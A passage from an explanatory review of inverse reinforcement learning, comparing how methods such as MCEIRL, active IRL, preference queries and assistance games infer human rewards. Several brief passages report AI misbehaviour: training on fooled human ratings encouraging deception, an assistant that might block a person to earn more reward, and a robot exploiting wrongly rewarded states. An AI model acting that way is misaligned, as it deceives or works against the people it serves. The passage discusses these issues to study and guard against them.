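An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit:

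- a planner that always returns the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

We can similarly reverse any sensible explanation, adding almost nothing to its length, by changing the sign of the reward and having the planner change it back before planning. Travellers with weights (2.20, −2.20) who favour better routes behave exactly like travellers with weights (−2.20, 2.20) who favour worse ones. A machine that adopted the second explanation and maximized its reward would head for the hazard.

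Opposite preferences can also explain the same act when the person is rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want the money and expect to win it, given the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better cards. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

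Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify many such effects and their sizes. But the case against relying on simplicity holds even without the conjecture, because a sensible explanation and its reversed version are about equally simple.

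Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may still be solvable. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A few modest assumptions of this kind, together with enough data, might resolve the remaining ambiguity. MCEIRL makes a much stronger assumption by fixing the planner completely. This excludes the reversed explanations, but the result then depends on how far real people differ from that planner.

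### Which errors does the causal entropy model tolerate?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies this question for unlimited data. The demonstrator turns the true reward into a policy in one way, and the learning method assumes another. The method returns some reward that would produce the observed policy if its assumption were right. A strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, while a weaker one requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

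Under the strict standard, the causal entropy model tolerates only one error, a wrong temperature. If people's choices depart from the model in any other way that it can still fit, the learned ranking will be wrong for at least one true reward.

Under the weaker standard, the choice rule of Bayesian IRL, which uses an ordinary maximum, leads to the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. MCEIRL has no such guarantee, because the demonstrator it assumes can favour a worse action that leaves more options open.

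For example, suppose one street leads to a single café and another to three identical cafés. A person who slightly prefers the cafés on the second street goes there 60% of the time. If all four cafés were equally good, MCEIRL would predict 75%, so it infers that the single café is better than each of the others by log 2, or 0.69. A machine acting on this reward would go to the wrong street. Bayesian IRL would infer that the cafés on the second street are better by log 1.5, or 0.41.

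Neither model meets even the weaker standard if the method assumes the wrong dynamics or the wrong discount factor. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even small errors of this sort can have large effects. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that the effects would be small.

One measure of the error in a learned reward compares it with the true reward. It first removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. It then scales what is left of each to length 1 and takes half the distance between the two results. A value of 0 means the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 means the opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated.

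By this measure, rewards that are almost as far apart as possible can produce almost the same behaviour. In the two-route example, 50.25% of travellers take the safe route under weights of (0.01, −0.01), and 49.75% take it under the opposite weights. A small bias or a finite sample can shift the share by half a percentage point, which is enough to reverse the inferred preference. The result holds for every model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. Requiring the reward to be large does not prevent this, because most of it may be shaping. The danger is greatest where people choose almost at random. If 90% of the recorded travellers take one route, it takes a much larger error to reverse the inferred preference.

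An error in the discount factor, however small, can push the distance to 0.5 or more, because the terms added by potential shaping cancel only at the right discount factor. If the method uses 0.99 and the demonstrator uses 0.98, a hundredth of the potential remains as if it were real reward, which is 10 units for a potential of 1,000. Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. A gamble that wins or loses 1,000 has an expected value of 0 if the chance of winning is 50%, but 20 if it is 51%.

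These are worst cases that rely on large rewards nearly canceling. Using a short list of features may rule them out, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In the two-route example, with only the goal and the hazard as features, the mistaken belief halves the difference but cannot change its sign. The learned reward then ranks all policies correctly, so its error by their measure is zero. But their measure ignores scale, and the wrong scale made the machine give bad advice once there was a toll to weigh against the hazard.

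### When does a small error stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a worst case. For any recorded data with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state but whose reward the method gets badly wrong. This demonstrator is unusually likely to take exactly the recorded actions, but not the actions very close to them. Real people are unlikely to behave like this, since someone who often turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees will not avoid turning it by 10.1 degrees.

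To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that one set of weights fits best, and that the log probability of every action is *strongly concave* in the weights. This means that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0. They then prove that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where θ* is the true weights and θ̃ the inferred ones. The divergence is between the demonstrator's choices and the choices that the model predicts for θ*, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. A better model of the person therefore tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

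The travellers with the mistaken belief provide a test of the bound. Both conditions hold if the difference θ_g − θ_h is the only unknown and is limited to values between 0 and 8.79. At the true difference, the model predicts the safe route 98.8% of the time, while the travellers take it 90% of the time, a divergence of 0.127. The value of c is only 0.003 because the choice probabilities hardly respond to the weights once the choice is nearly certain. The bound therefore allows a squared error of up to 84. The actual squared error is 4.39², or 19.3, which is within the bound, but the method still misses half of the travellers' aversion to the hazard.

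The conditions are also demanding. Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom determine a single reward, and that two rewards can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. They also find strong concavity hard to interpret. Even MCEIRL's own choice rule can violate this condition, as in the rooms-and-buttons example, where the likelihood was not concave. Hong and colleagues give their own counterexample and warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to very bad inferences that go unnoticed.

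For a demonstrator with wrong beliefs about the dynamics, they bound the divergence by

2|A|·R_max·Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward and Δ the largest total error in the believed transition probabilities for any action. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 800Δ. A total error of just 0.01 then allows a divergence of 8, so the formula says little about practical cases.

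In grid-world experiments, simulated demonstrators had to reach a goal without falling into lava, or settle for a smaller reward on the way. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some misjudged the power of the engines. Others were still learning the game, which the researchers simulated by stopping a program's training early. In each case, the error in the reward rose gradually with the divergence.

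Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers first assumed a near-optimal player, then blended in more and more of the imitation policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the human one. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because only the landing pad's position was unknown. Every improved model was also a mixture that already contained the right answer, which someone trying to improve a model of human behaviour would not have.

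Recordings that include a period of learning also cause difficulty, because no single policy describes people's behaviour throughout. Suppose travellers take the safe route on 81% of early journeys and 99% of an equal number of later ones. The overall share is again 90%, and MCEIRL infers a difference of 4.39. The early journeys alone would give 2.90 and the later ones 9.19. Leaving out the early recordings would help if the analyst can tell when the learning ended.

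### When biased choices reveal more

Biased demonstrations can still contain information about the reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased demonstrators in *Human irrationality* by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Changing the transition probabilities makes a demonstrator optimistic or too sure of being in control, changing the rewards makes one averse to losses, and changing the discounting makes one short-sighted. They used simulations partly because nobody can check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one.

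Researchers tested inference on 20 random decision problems with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They calculated each reward function's probability from up to 30 recorded steps, and scored the result by the probability assigned to the true one.

Treating biased demonstrators as merely noisy worked very badly, and could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial probabilities. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they do not plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. Fitting the standard model to this choice makes the nearby reward look almost as good as the larger one.

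When the learner modeled the bias correctly, though, biased demonstrators were often more informative than optimal ones. This held for at least one strength of every bias tested except loss aversion. A simulated driving task shows why. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. There were four possible rewards, so identifying the right one with certainty would provide log 4 = 1.386 units of information. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004 units, compared with 0.562 for five steps and 0.696 for three.

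Random error can be informative for the same reason. An optimal traveller takes the safe route whenever the goal is even slightly better than the hazard, while a noisy traveller's occasional shortcuts indicate how much better the goal is.

Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model of a person's bias often beats the standard model. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually helped, as did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. But learning more from a biased person than from an optimal one requires a precise model of the bias.

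### Learning the biases from data

If nobody knows which biases a person has, a program could try to learn them. Shah and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study. They represented the planner as a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers carry out approximate steps of value iteration. Once the network has learned to turn rewards into the demonstrator's policies, the program can infer a reward from an observed policy by adjusting the reward until the network's output matches that policy.

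Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. For one version of the method, they also supplied the true reward in some of the tasks. For the other, they supplied no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. This second version started from a network that imitated an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

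The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator: one that was optimal, one that was short-sighted, one that gave in to temptation, one that guarded against it, one that was too confident about where its moves would lead, and one that was not confident enough. Each also had a noisy version. The methods had 8,000 demonstrated policies to learn from, and the version with known rewards used 7,000 of these to train the planner. The scores below are the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

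| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact soft value iteration | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit was small compared with the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact planner. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning did best even though it did not account for the biases. With noise, the exact planner's score fell by half, and both learned planners did much better.

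The version without known rewards needed its initial training on an optimal agent. When the researchers left that training out, it scored 2.6%. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, it predicted actions on new grids better without the training than with it, with 72.4% correct against 63.6%. Good predictions of behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training examples are behaviour for which the reward is known. One part of the network summarises a set of trajectories, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. The behaviour can be suboptimal in any way, as long as it is related to the reward in the same way in training and in use. They prove that, with unlimited data and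 a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. A policy that is optimal for this average also has the highest expected true return.

On Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, their method matched or beat the learned planner for every type of demonstrator. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states each. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only gestured, reaching towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true reward. Adversarial IRL and two methods that copy behaviour made no progress.

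The method needs a lot of labelled data for difficult tasks. In a harder test, where the demonstrator circled the wrong place, the pick-and-place score was 78% with the full training set but 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the network sometimes gave high rewards to the wrong states, and the robot exploited them.

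Schwarzer and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by supplying the rewards that behaviour alone cannot reveal. In their experiments, they took these rewards from the simulator. With people, a researcher could assign the goals, for example by telling each participant which object to fetch. The method would then rely on people pursuing their own goals in the same way as assigned ones.

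## What makes the method passive, and what does that cost?

Correcting an ambiguous or biased record often requires new data, such as demonstrations in a second environment or behaviour with a known reward. MCEIRL is a *passive* method, so it cannot collect such data. It neither chooses the demonstrations it learns from nor queries the demonstrator.

A method is passive if the demonstrations are complete before the fit begins and nothing the program computes affects which situations the demonstrator faces or what anyone asks them. A taxi company that refits its model every night on the day's trips still has a passive method, as long as the model doesn't influence where the taxis go.

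Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They call data passive when the robot only watches, as with demonstrations, and active when the robot chooses the questions that people answer.

A method is passive if it doesn't interact with the person while it learns, even if it interacts with the environment. Standard MCEIRL doesn't interact with the environment either, because it takes the dynamics as an input. Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL run trial policies in a simulator or on a real robot, but they are also passive. For example, the robot that learned to pour almonds made many attempts of its own, but the human demonstrations stayed the same throughout.

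A method can also be active without any back-and-forth with the demonstrator. Villin and colleagues describe a version of their method that picks all its environments before anyone has demonstrated anything. This version is still active because the program chooses where the person will act.

### What a fixed record allows

Passive methods can use records that already exist. The Pittsburgh drivers were taking passengers to their destinations, and the Google Maps study had 110 million routes to train on, more than any research budget would pay people to demonstrate. The people recorded do nothing extra and need not know that a program will learn from the record. This raises questions of consent, but it also means they have no reason to change their behavior for the program.

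A passive learner also can't influence its evidence while it learns. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) points out that people who rate an assistant's responses can be fooled into approving unhelpful ones, so training on their ratings can encourage deception. A learner that studies recorded routes can't change what a driver did last March. This protection ends once a machine acts on the learned reward and someone adds the results to the next record, as may happen when drivers follow a navigation app's suggestions.

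### One question about staying at home

In the two-route example, the weights (4.39, 0), (2.20, −2.20) and (0, −4.39) fit the recorded journeys equally well, but they imply different numbers of people who would rather stay at home. Suppose an analyst gives each set of weights a probability of 1/3. Any further route choice has the same probability under all three sets, so after a million more recorded journeys the analyst's probabilities are still 1/3 each.

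Now the analyst asks one traveller, "Would you rather take the safe route or stay at home?" If people answer questions by the same exponential rule they use when travelling, Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities:

| Evidence | (4.39, 0) | (2.20, −2.20) | (0, −4.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of route recordings | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| One answer: safe route | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| One answer: stay at home | 2% | 16% | 82% |

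The usual measure of a question's usefulness is its *expected information gain*, the average amount by which the answer reduces the entropy of the analyst's beliefs. This question has an expected gain of 0.14, compared with log 3 = 1.10 for one that would leave the analyst completely certain. The question "Which route would you take?" has an expected gain of zero, even though the analyst can't be sure of the answer.

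A better-chosen question would raise the gain to 0.25. If travelling carried a toll of 2.20, the three sets of weights would predict that 90%, 50% and 10% of people choose the safe route over staying at home.

Researchers have given up passivity in several ways:

| Approach | What the program decides | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRL | Where the next demonstration starts, or in which environment | Demonstrates on request |
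| Repeated IRL | The task, or only its own policy for a task it is given | Demonstrates, in some versions only after a mistake |
| Preference queries | Which recorded or simulated behaviours to compare | Demonstrates first, then picks favourites |
| Assistance games | How to act beside the person | Acts, and may teach or correct |

### Choosing where the demonstrator acts

Lopes and colleagues introduced active IRL in 2009. Their program keeps a probability distribution over rewards and computes the uncertainty in the person's action probabilities in each state. It then selects the state with the most uncertainty, and the person says what they would do there.

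Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for choosing which situations a person demonstrates: human time is scarce, and the risky situations in which a machine most needs to be reliable may be rare in ordinary records. They also object to asking about isolated states, because driving in a simulator for a while is more natural than labelling unrelated snapshots. Their method therefore chooses only the starting state and lets the person continue from there.

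The rule for choosing what to ask matters a great deal. Under Lopes's rule, the program may ask about a state where the best action is already clear and only its exact probability is in doubt. A 2023 method requests whole trajectories through states where the person's next action is hard to predict, and this can fail completely. Bajgar and colleagues give the example of a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the person picks at random. Because the action stays as unpredictable as possible, the program may keep asking for demonstrations from the jail forever and learn nothing.

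Their own rule estimates how much a demonstration would reveal about the machine's *regret*, the reward it loses by taking the action it currently prefers instead of the best one. They prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the machine's policy is nearly optimal with high probability, and call it the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy demonstrators. The guarantee assumes that the machine is given the dynamics and the demonstrator's noise level.

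Villin and colleagues choose the environment instead. For each available environment, they calculate how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to a change in the reward weights. In the two-route example, route choices give no information about the common level of the two weights. Adding the option of staying at home raises the information to p(1 − p) per journey, where p is the share of people who travel. This is 0.083 under the weights (2.20, −2.20).

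Their method first goes through the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where it has the least. They tested it with simulated demonstrators on sets of 100 random mazes, each with three possible goals. A variant that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. Their original method, which began by taking the mazes in turn, caught up with this variant only after about 60 demonstrations.

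Some of the most useful mazes were ones where walls cut off every goal but left open space. The demonstrator wandered evenly in them, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. Records of ordinary behaviour would hardly ever contain such a case.

The benefit of actively choosing environments depends on how they differ. When all of them gave the same information, choosing among them didn't help, and when all were about equally different, the active method visited them almost in rotation anyway. The approach also requires environments that are easy to change. Researchers in a robotics laboratory can move an object or alter its weight between demonstrations, but they can't make similar changes to a city such as Pittsburgh.

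### Corrections and chosen tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models a person as having lasting preferences that apply to every task, while each task adds its own known reward. Its example is a self-driving car. A reward for parking is easy to write, but courtesy to other drivers is a lasting preference that is hard to spell out.

If the program may design the tasks, it can find the lasting preferences by binary search. In every state, it lets the person either stay for good or move to a reference state worth zero. Someone who stays must value the state, including the task's added reward, at zero or more. The program then raises or lowers the added reward and repeats the task, as the analyst did with the toll. Each round halves the range of possible values for every state at once. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven rounds bring the error below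 0.01, however many states there are.

This speed depends on strong assumptions. The person must be perfectly optimal, each demonstration must show what they would do from every starting state, and the program must be able to create any task. A person who makes mistakes would sometimes give a wrong answer, and a binary search never rechecks earlier answers.

Amin and colleagues also study a program that has to take tasks as they come. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates only if the policy falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε. The program keeps an ellipsoid of weights that might be right and acts on the weights at its centre. Each correction rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of the centre, so the volume keeps shrinking. For d weights, each between −1 and 1, the number of corrections is at most

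2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε).

With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 48 corrections for two weights and about 5,300 for 22, no matter how many tasks follow. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method needs at least a number of corrections proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of weights and ε is the tolerance.

The guarantee limits the program's mistakes but doesn't ensure that it learns the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the program copies the first correction and never errs again, but it learns nothing more about the reward. The person also has to judge every proposed policy. Amin and colleagues reply that a yes or no is enough, and that a fault the person fails to notice should arguably not count as a mistake. The second claim is harder to accept for faults whose harm takes time to appear.

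### Demonstrations first, then questions

A demonstration carries a lot of information, but the person giving it decides what it is about. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, but the program can aim it at whatever it still doesn't know. Bıyık and colleagues combine them in a method called DemPref. It turns a few demonstrations into initial beliefs about the weights θ of a linear reward:

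b(θ) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ·Σφ(τ)).

P(θ) is the prior, the sum runs over the demonstrated trajectories, and β represents how reliable the demonstrations are. The formula leaves out the normalising constant, which also depends on θ. As a result, the formula favours weights that agree with the demonstrated features but, unlike MCEIRL, does not compare the demonstrated choices with other possible ones.

The robot then shows the person two trajectories, asks which is better, updates its beliefs, and repeats. It scores each possible question by information gain, which equals

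(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty about it).

The second term rules out questions whose answers neither the robot nor the person can predict, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. An earlier rule, *volume removal*, lacks this term, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that it gives a perfect score to a comparison between two identical trajectories. In their tests, people found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier to answer.

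They also prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions, if people demonstrate as the model assumes. Demonstrations provide the same information whenever they are given, but giving them first helps the robot choose better questions. In simulations, one demonstration and ten questions did as well as 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. But in the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot learned more slowly after starting with three demonstrations than with one.

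In one study, 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, while keeping the arm low. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and Bayesian IRL, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They rated the robot trained with questions as better at the task and preferred that system for future use (p < 0.05 for both). They did not rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297), partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate, or more than 11 minutes in all.

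The robots trained only on demonstrations often didn't reach for the target. They had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly, and it stood closer to the robot in one of the tests. People also struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so bad demonstrations partly explain the result. A method that learns from recordings of people using their own hands would not have this problem.

Asking people questions can also reveal preferences that their behaviour doesn't show. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. MCEIRL would learn the wrong reward for the car from these people's driving, no matter how accurately it described that driving.

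### Learning and acting together

The approaches so far still learn a reward first and act on it later, at least within each task. An *assistance game* has no such division. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot who act in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

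where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. Only the person knows θ. A solution is a pair of policies that together earn the highest expected reward, given the initial probabilities of different θ.

The robot is rewarded when the person gets what they want. If someone's morning routine shows that they want coffee, the robot should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The definition doesn't require the robot to learn, but it gets more reward if it does. It can learn by asking a question, waiting to see what the person does next, or making a harmless first attempt, and it does so when the information is worth the delay.

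Assistance games make planning harder because the robot has to plan over its own beliefs, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the number of hidden states needed is only the number of ordinary states times the number of possible values of θ, far fewer than cooperative games need in general. The problem is still hard, and for years researchers solved assistance games only for around ten possible goals or fewer.

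Laidlaw and colleagues next used a version of the computer game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can also place and break blocks. Each correct action by either of them earns 1 point, and each incorrect action loses 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost points. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

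They compared it with an assistant trained to predict what builders do and then to imitate an expert helper. With a simulated builder, the results were:

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. The assistant learned from corrections. When it built a wall one block too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the row.

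The imitator had recordings of only nine sessions with an expert helper, so the comparison was not strict. *AssistanceZero* also doesn't test a machine that learns a reward from recordings and then acts on it alone. Its results show that assistance games can work at this scale, but not how much of the benefit comes from interaction.

### People who know they are teaching

MCEIRL assumes that demonstrators pursue their own reward without adjusting their behaviour for an observer. Someone teaching a robot has a reason to act differently, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach.

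In their example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that the person prefers staples in general, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterwards.

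They also tested this with a learner that used MaxEnt IRL, on a grid where several areas had high rewards. A simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed. A simulated teacher also visited other good areas, because it chose a path whose features resembled the averages the learner would expect from the true reward. Over 500 random reward functions, the learner did better with the teacher on every measure. It learned most when it expected a moderate amount of noise. A learner that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between rewards that have the same best path.

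Assuming that people are teaching can also mislead a program, as Milli and Dragan (2019) show in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* with an example about walking on grass. If grass is allowed, a person just going somewhere uses the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to grass being allowed or forbidden, and then observes someone on the pavement. If it interprets the demonstration literally, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, which is unjustified if the person was just walking.

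In any game with a shared payoff, a literal program paired with a teaching person does at least as well as the opposite mismatch, a program that expects teaching paired with a literal person. The proof has two steps. First, a teacher by definition does at least as well with the literal program as a literal person does. Second, the literal program is the best response to a literal person, so a program that expects teaching can't do better with that person.

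They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player points. Some people played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. As the theory predicts, the program that assumes people are teaching did badly with people who weren't. Surprisingly, it also did no better than the literal program with people who were, and the literal program was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate.

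One reason is that some people who are told to teach don't do so. The teaching model better described only 70.0% of those people, while the literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only playing. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the program that expected teaching still got 90% right, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

This favours MCEIRL's literal reading, at least when nobody has a good model of how people teach, but it doesn't make that reading correct. Suppose the travellers in the two-route example want to show a robot that the hazard is dangerous, so they take the safe route every time. MCEIRL would then push the difference between the weights towards infinity, even though the travellers only meant to be clear. Records of people who aren't trying to teach avoid this problem.

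### What interaction costs

Because every question takes up someone's time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, set by the designer, from each question's information gain. They prove that the robot should stop asking when the penalty exceeds the information gain for every remaining question. The designer has to decide how much information justifies a minute of someone's time, and the rule is only as good as that decision.

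Interaction also adds computation, because a program that uses several environments has to solve a separate decision problem for each one whenever the weights change. Villin and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which they have tested only on problems small enough for exact calculation. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In their setting, the assistant sees only the person's actions, not the state of the world the person is responding to.

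Above all, an interactive method needs a model of how people respond to it. MCEIRL needs a model of the person too, but only of someone acting alone. *AssistanceZero* compared several models of the builder with recordings of five people:

| Model of the builder | Prediction error on real actions | House completed after 5 minutes, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, close to Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 96% |
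| Imitation of recorded builders | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | – | 42% |

The model closest to MCEIRL's assumption was the worst at predicting people's behavior, and it built far too fast. *AssistanceZero* used the combined model to train its final assistant, so even this interactive method relied on passively recorded demonstrations.

An assistant with a wrong model of the people it helps can harm them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still finding out which of several options they liked. An assistant that accounted for this improved their results. An assistant that assumed these people already knew what they liked, and only occasionally chose wrongly, could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

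Interaction also lets a machine influence the person. In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to make learning easier. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. A shared reward removes that incentive, but the assistant learns what to expect from a simulated person during training, and real people may react differently.

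## Why is it a typical algorithm for learning from human feedback?

In an assistance game, the machine learns and acts at the same time. Most other methods for learning what people want, including MCEIRL, follow four steps:

1. Collect some human behaviour.
2. Assume a rule by which a reward would produce that behaviour.
3. Find the reward that best explains the behaviour under that rule.
4. Optimise that reward.

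In MCEIRL, the behaviour is a set of demonstrations, and the rule linking it to reward is the soft Bellman recursion. Maximum likelihood finds the reward weights, and a planner then searches for a policy that maximises the learned reward. Other methods use a different kind of behaviour, rule or fitting procedure but keep the same structure.

### Behaviour as a choice between options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one choice rule can cover many kinds of human behaviour. To apply it, we have to say which options the person chose from and what each option means for the robot. Call the set of options C. A *grounding* ψ translates each option into a trajectory, or into a probability distribution over trajectories. The person then chooses option c with probability

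P(c | r, C) = exp(k E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp(k E[r(ψ(c′))]),

where k is the rationality parameter and E averages over the trajectories that an option might lead to.

| Behaviour | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory |
| Switching a robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
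| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | A random trajectory that obeys it |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from maximum entropy. Suppose we know only that a person's choices earn, on average, a reward within ε of the best available. The most uncertain distribution that fits this fact has the exponential form, and a larger ε gives a smaller k. MCEIRL's derivation is similar but starts from average features instead of average reward.

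Other behaviour, such as using an off switch, can add to what we learn from demonstrations. Suppose again that the weights are (4.39, 0), (2.20, −2.20) or (0, −4.39), with a probability of 1/3 each. A robot at the start heads for the shortcut, and its owner can switch it off for a reward of 0. With k = 1, the owner would do so with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 under the three sets of weights. If we saw the owner switch it off once, our probabilities for the three sets would become 7%, 33% and 60%.

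This inference depends on correctly identifying the options the person was choosing between. An owner who wasn't watching the robot did not choose to let it continue, and a driver who has never heard of a side street has not rejected it. Jeon and colleagues warn that the assumed options may be wrong whenever the person isn't shown an explicit list.

### From demonstrations to the Bradley–Terry formula

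When every action has a certain outcome, MCEIRL gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp r(τ), where r(τ) is its total reward. If a person has to choose between just two trajectories by the same rule, the probability of preferring the first is

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = exp r(τ₁) / [exp r(τ₁) + exp r(τ₂)] = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)),

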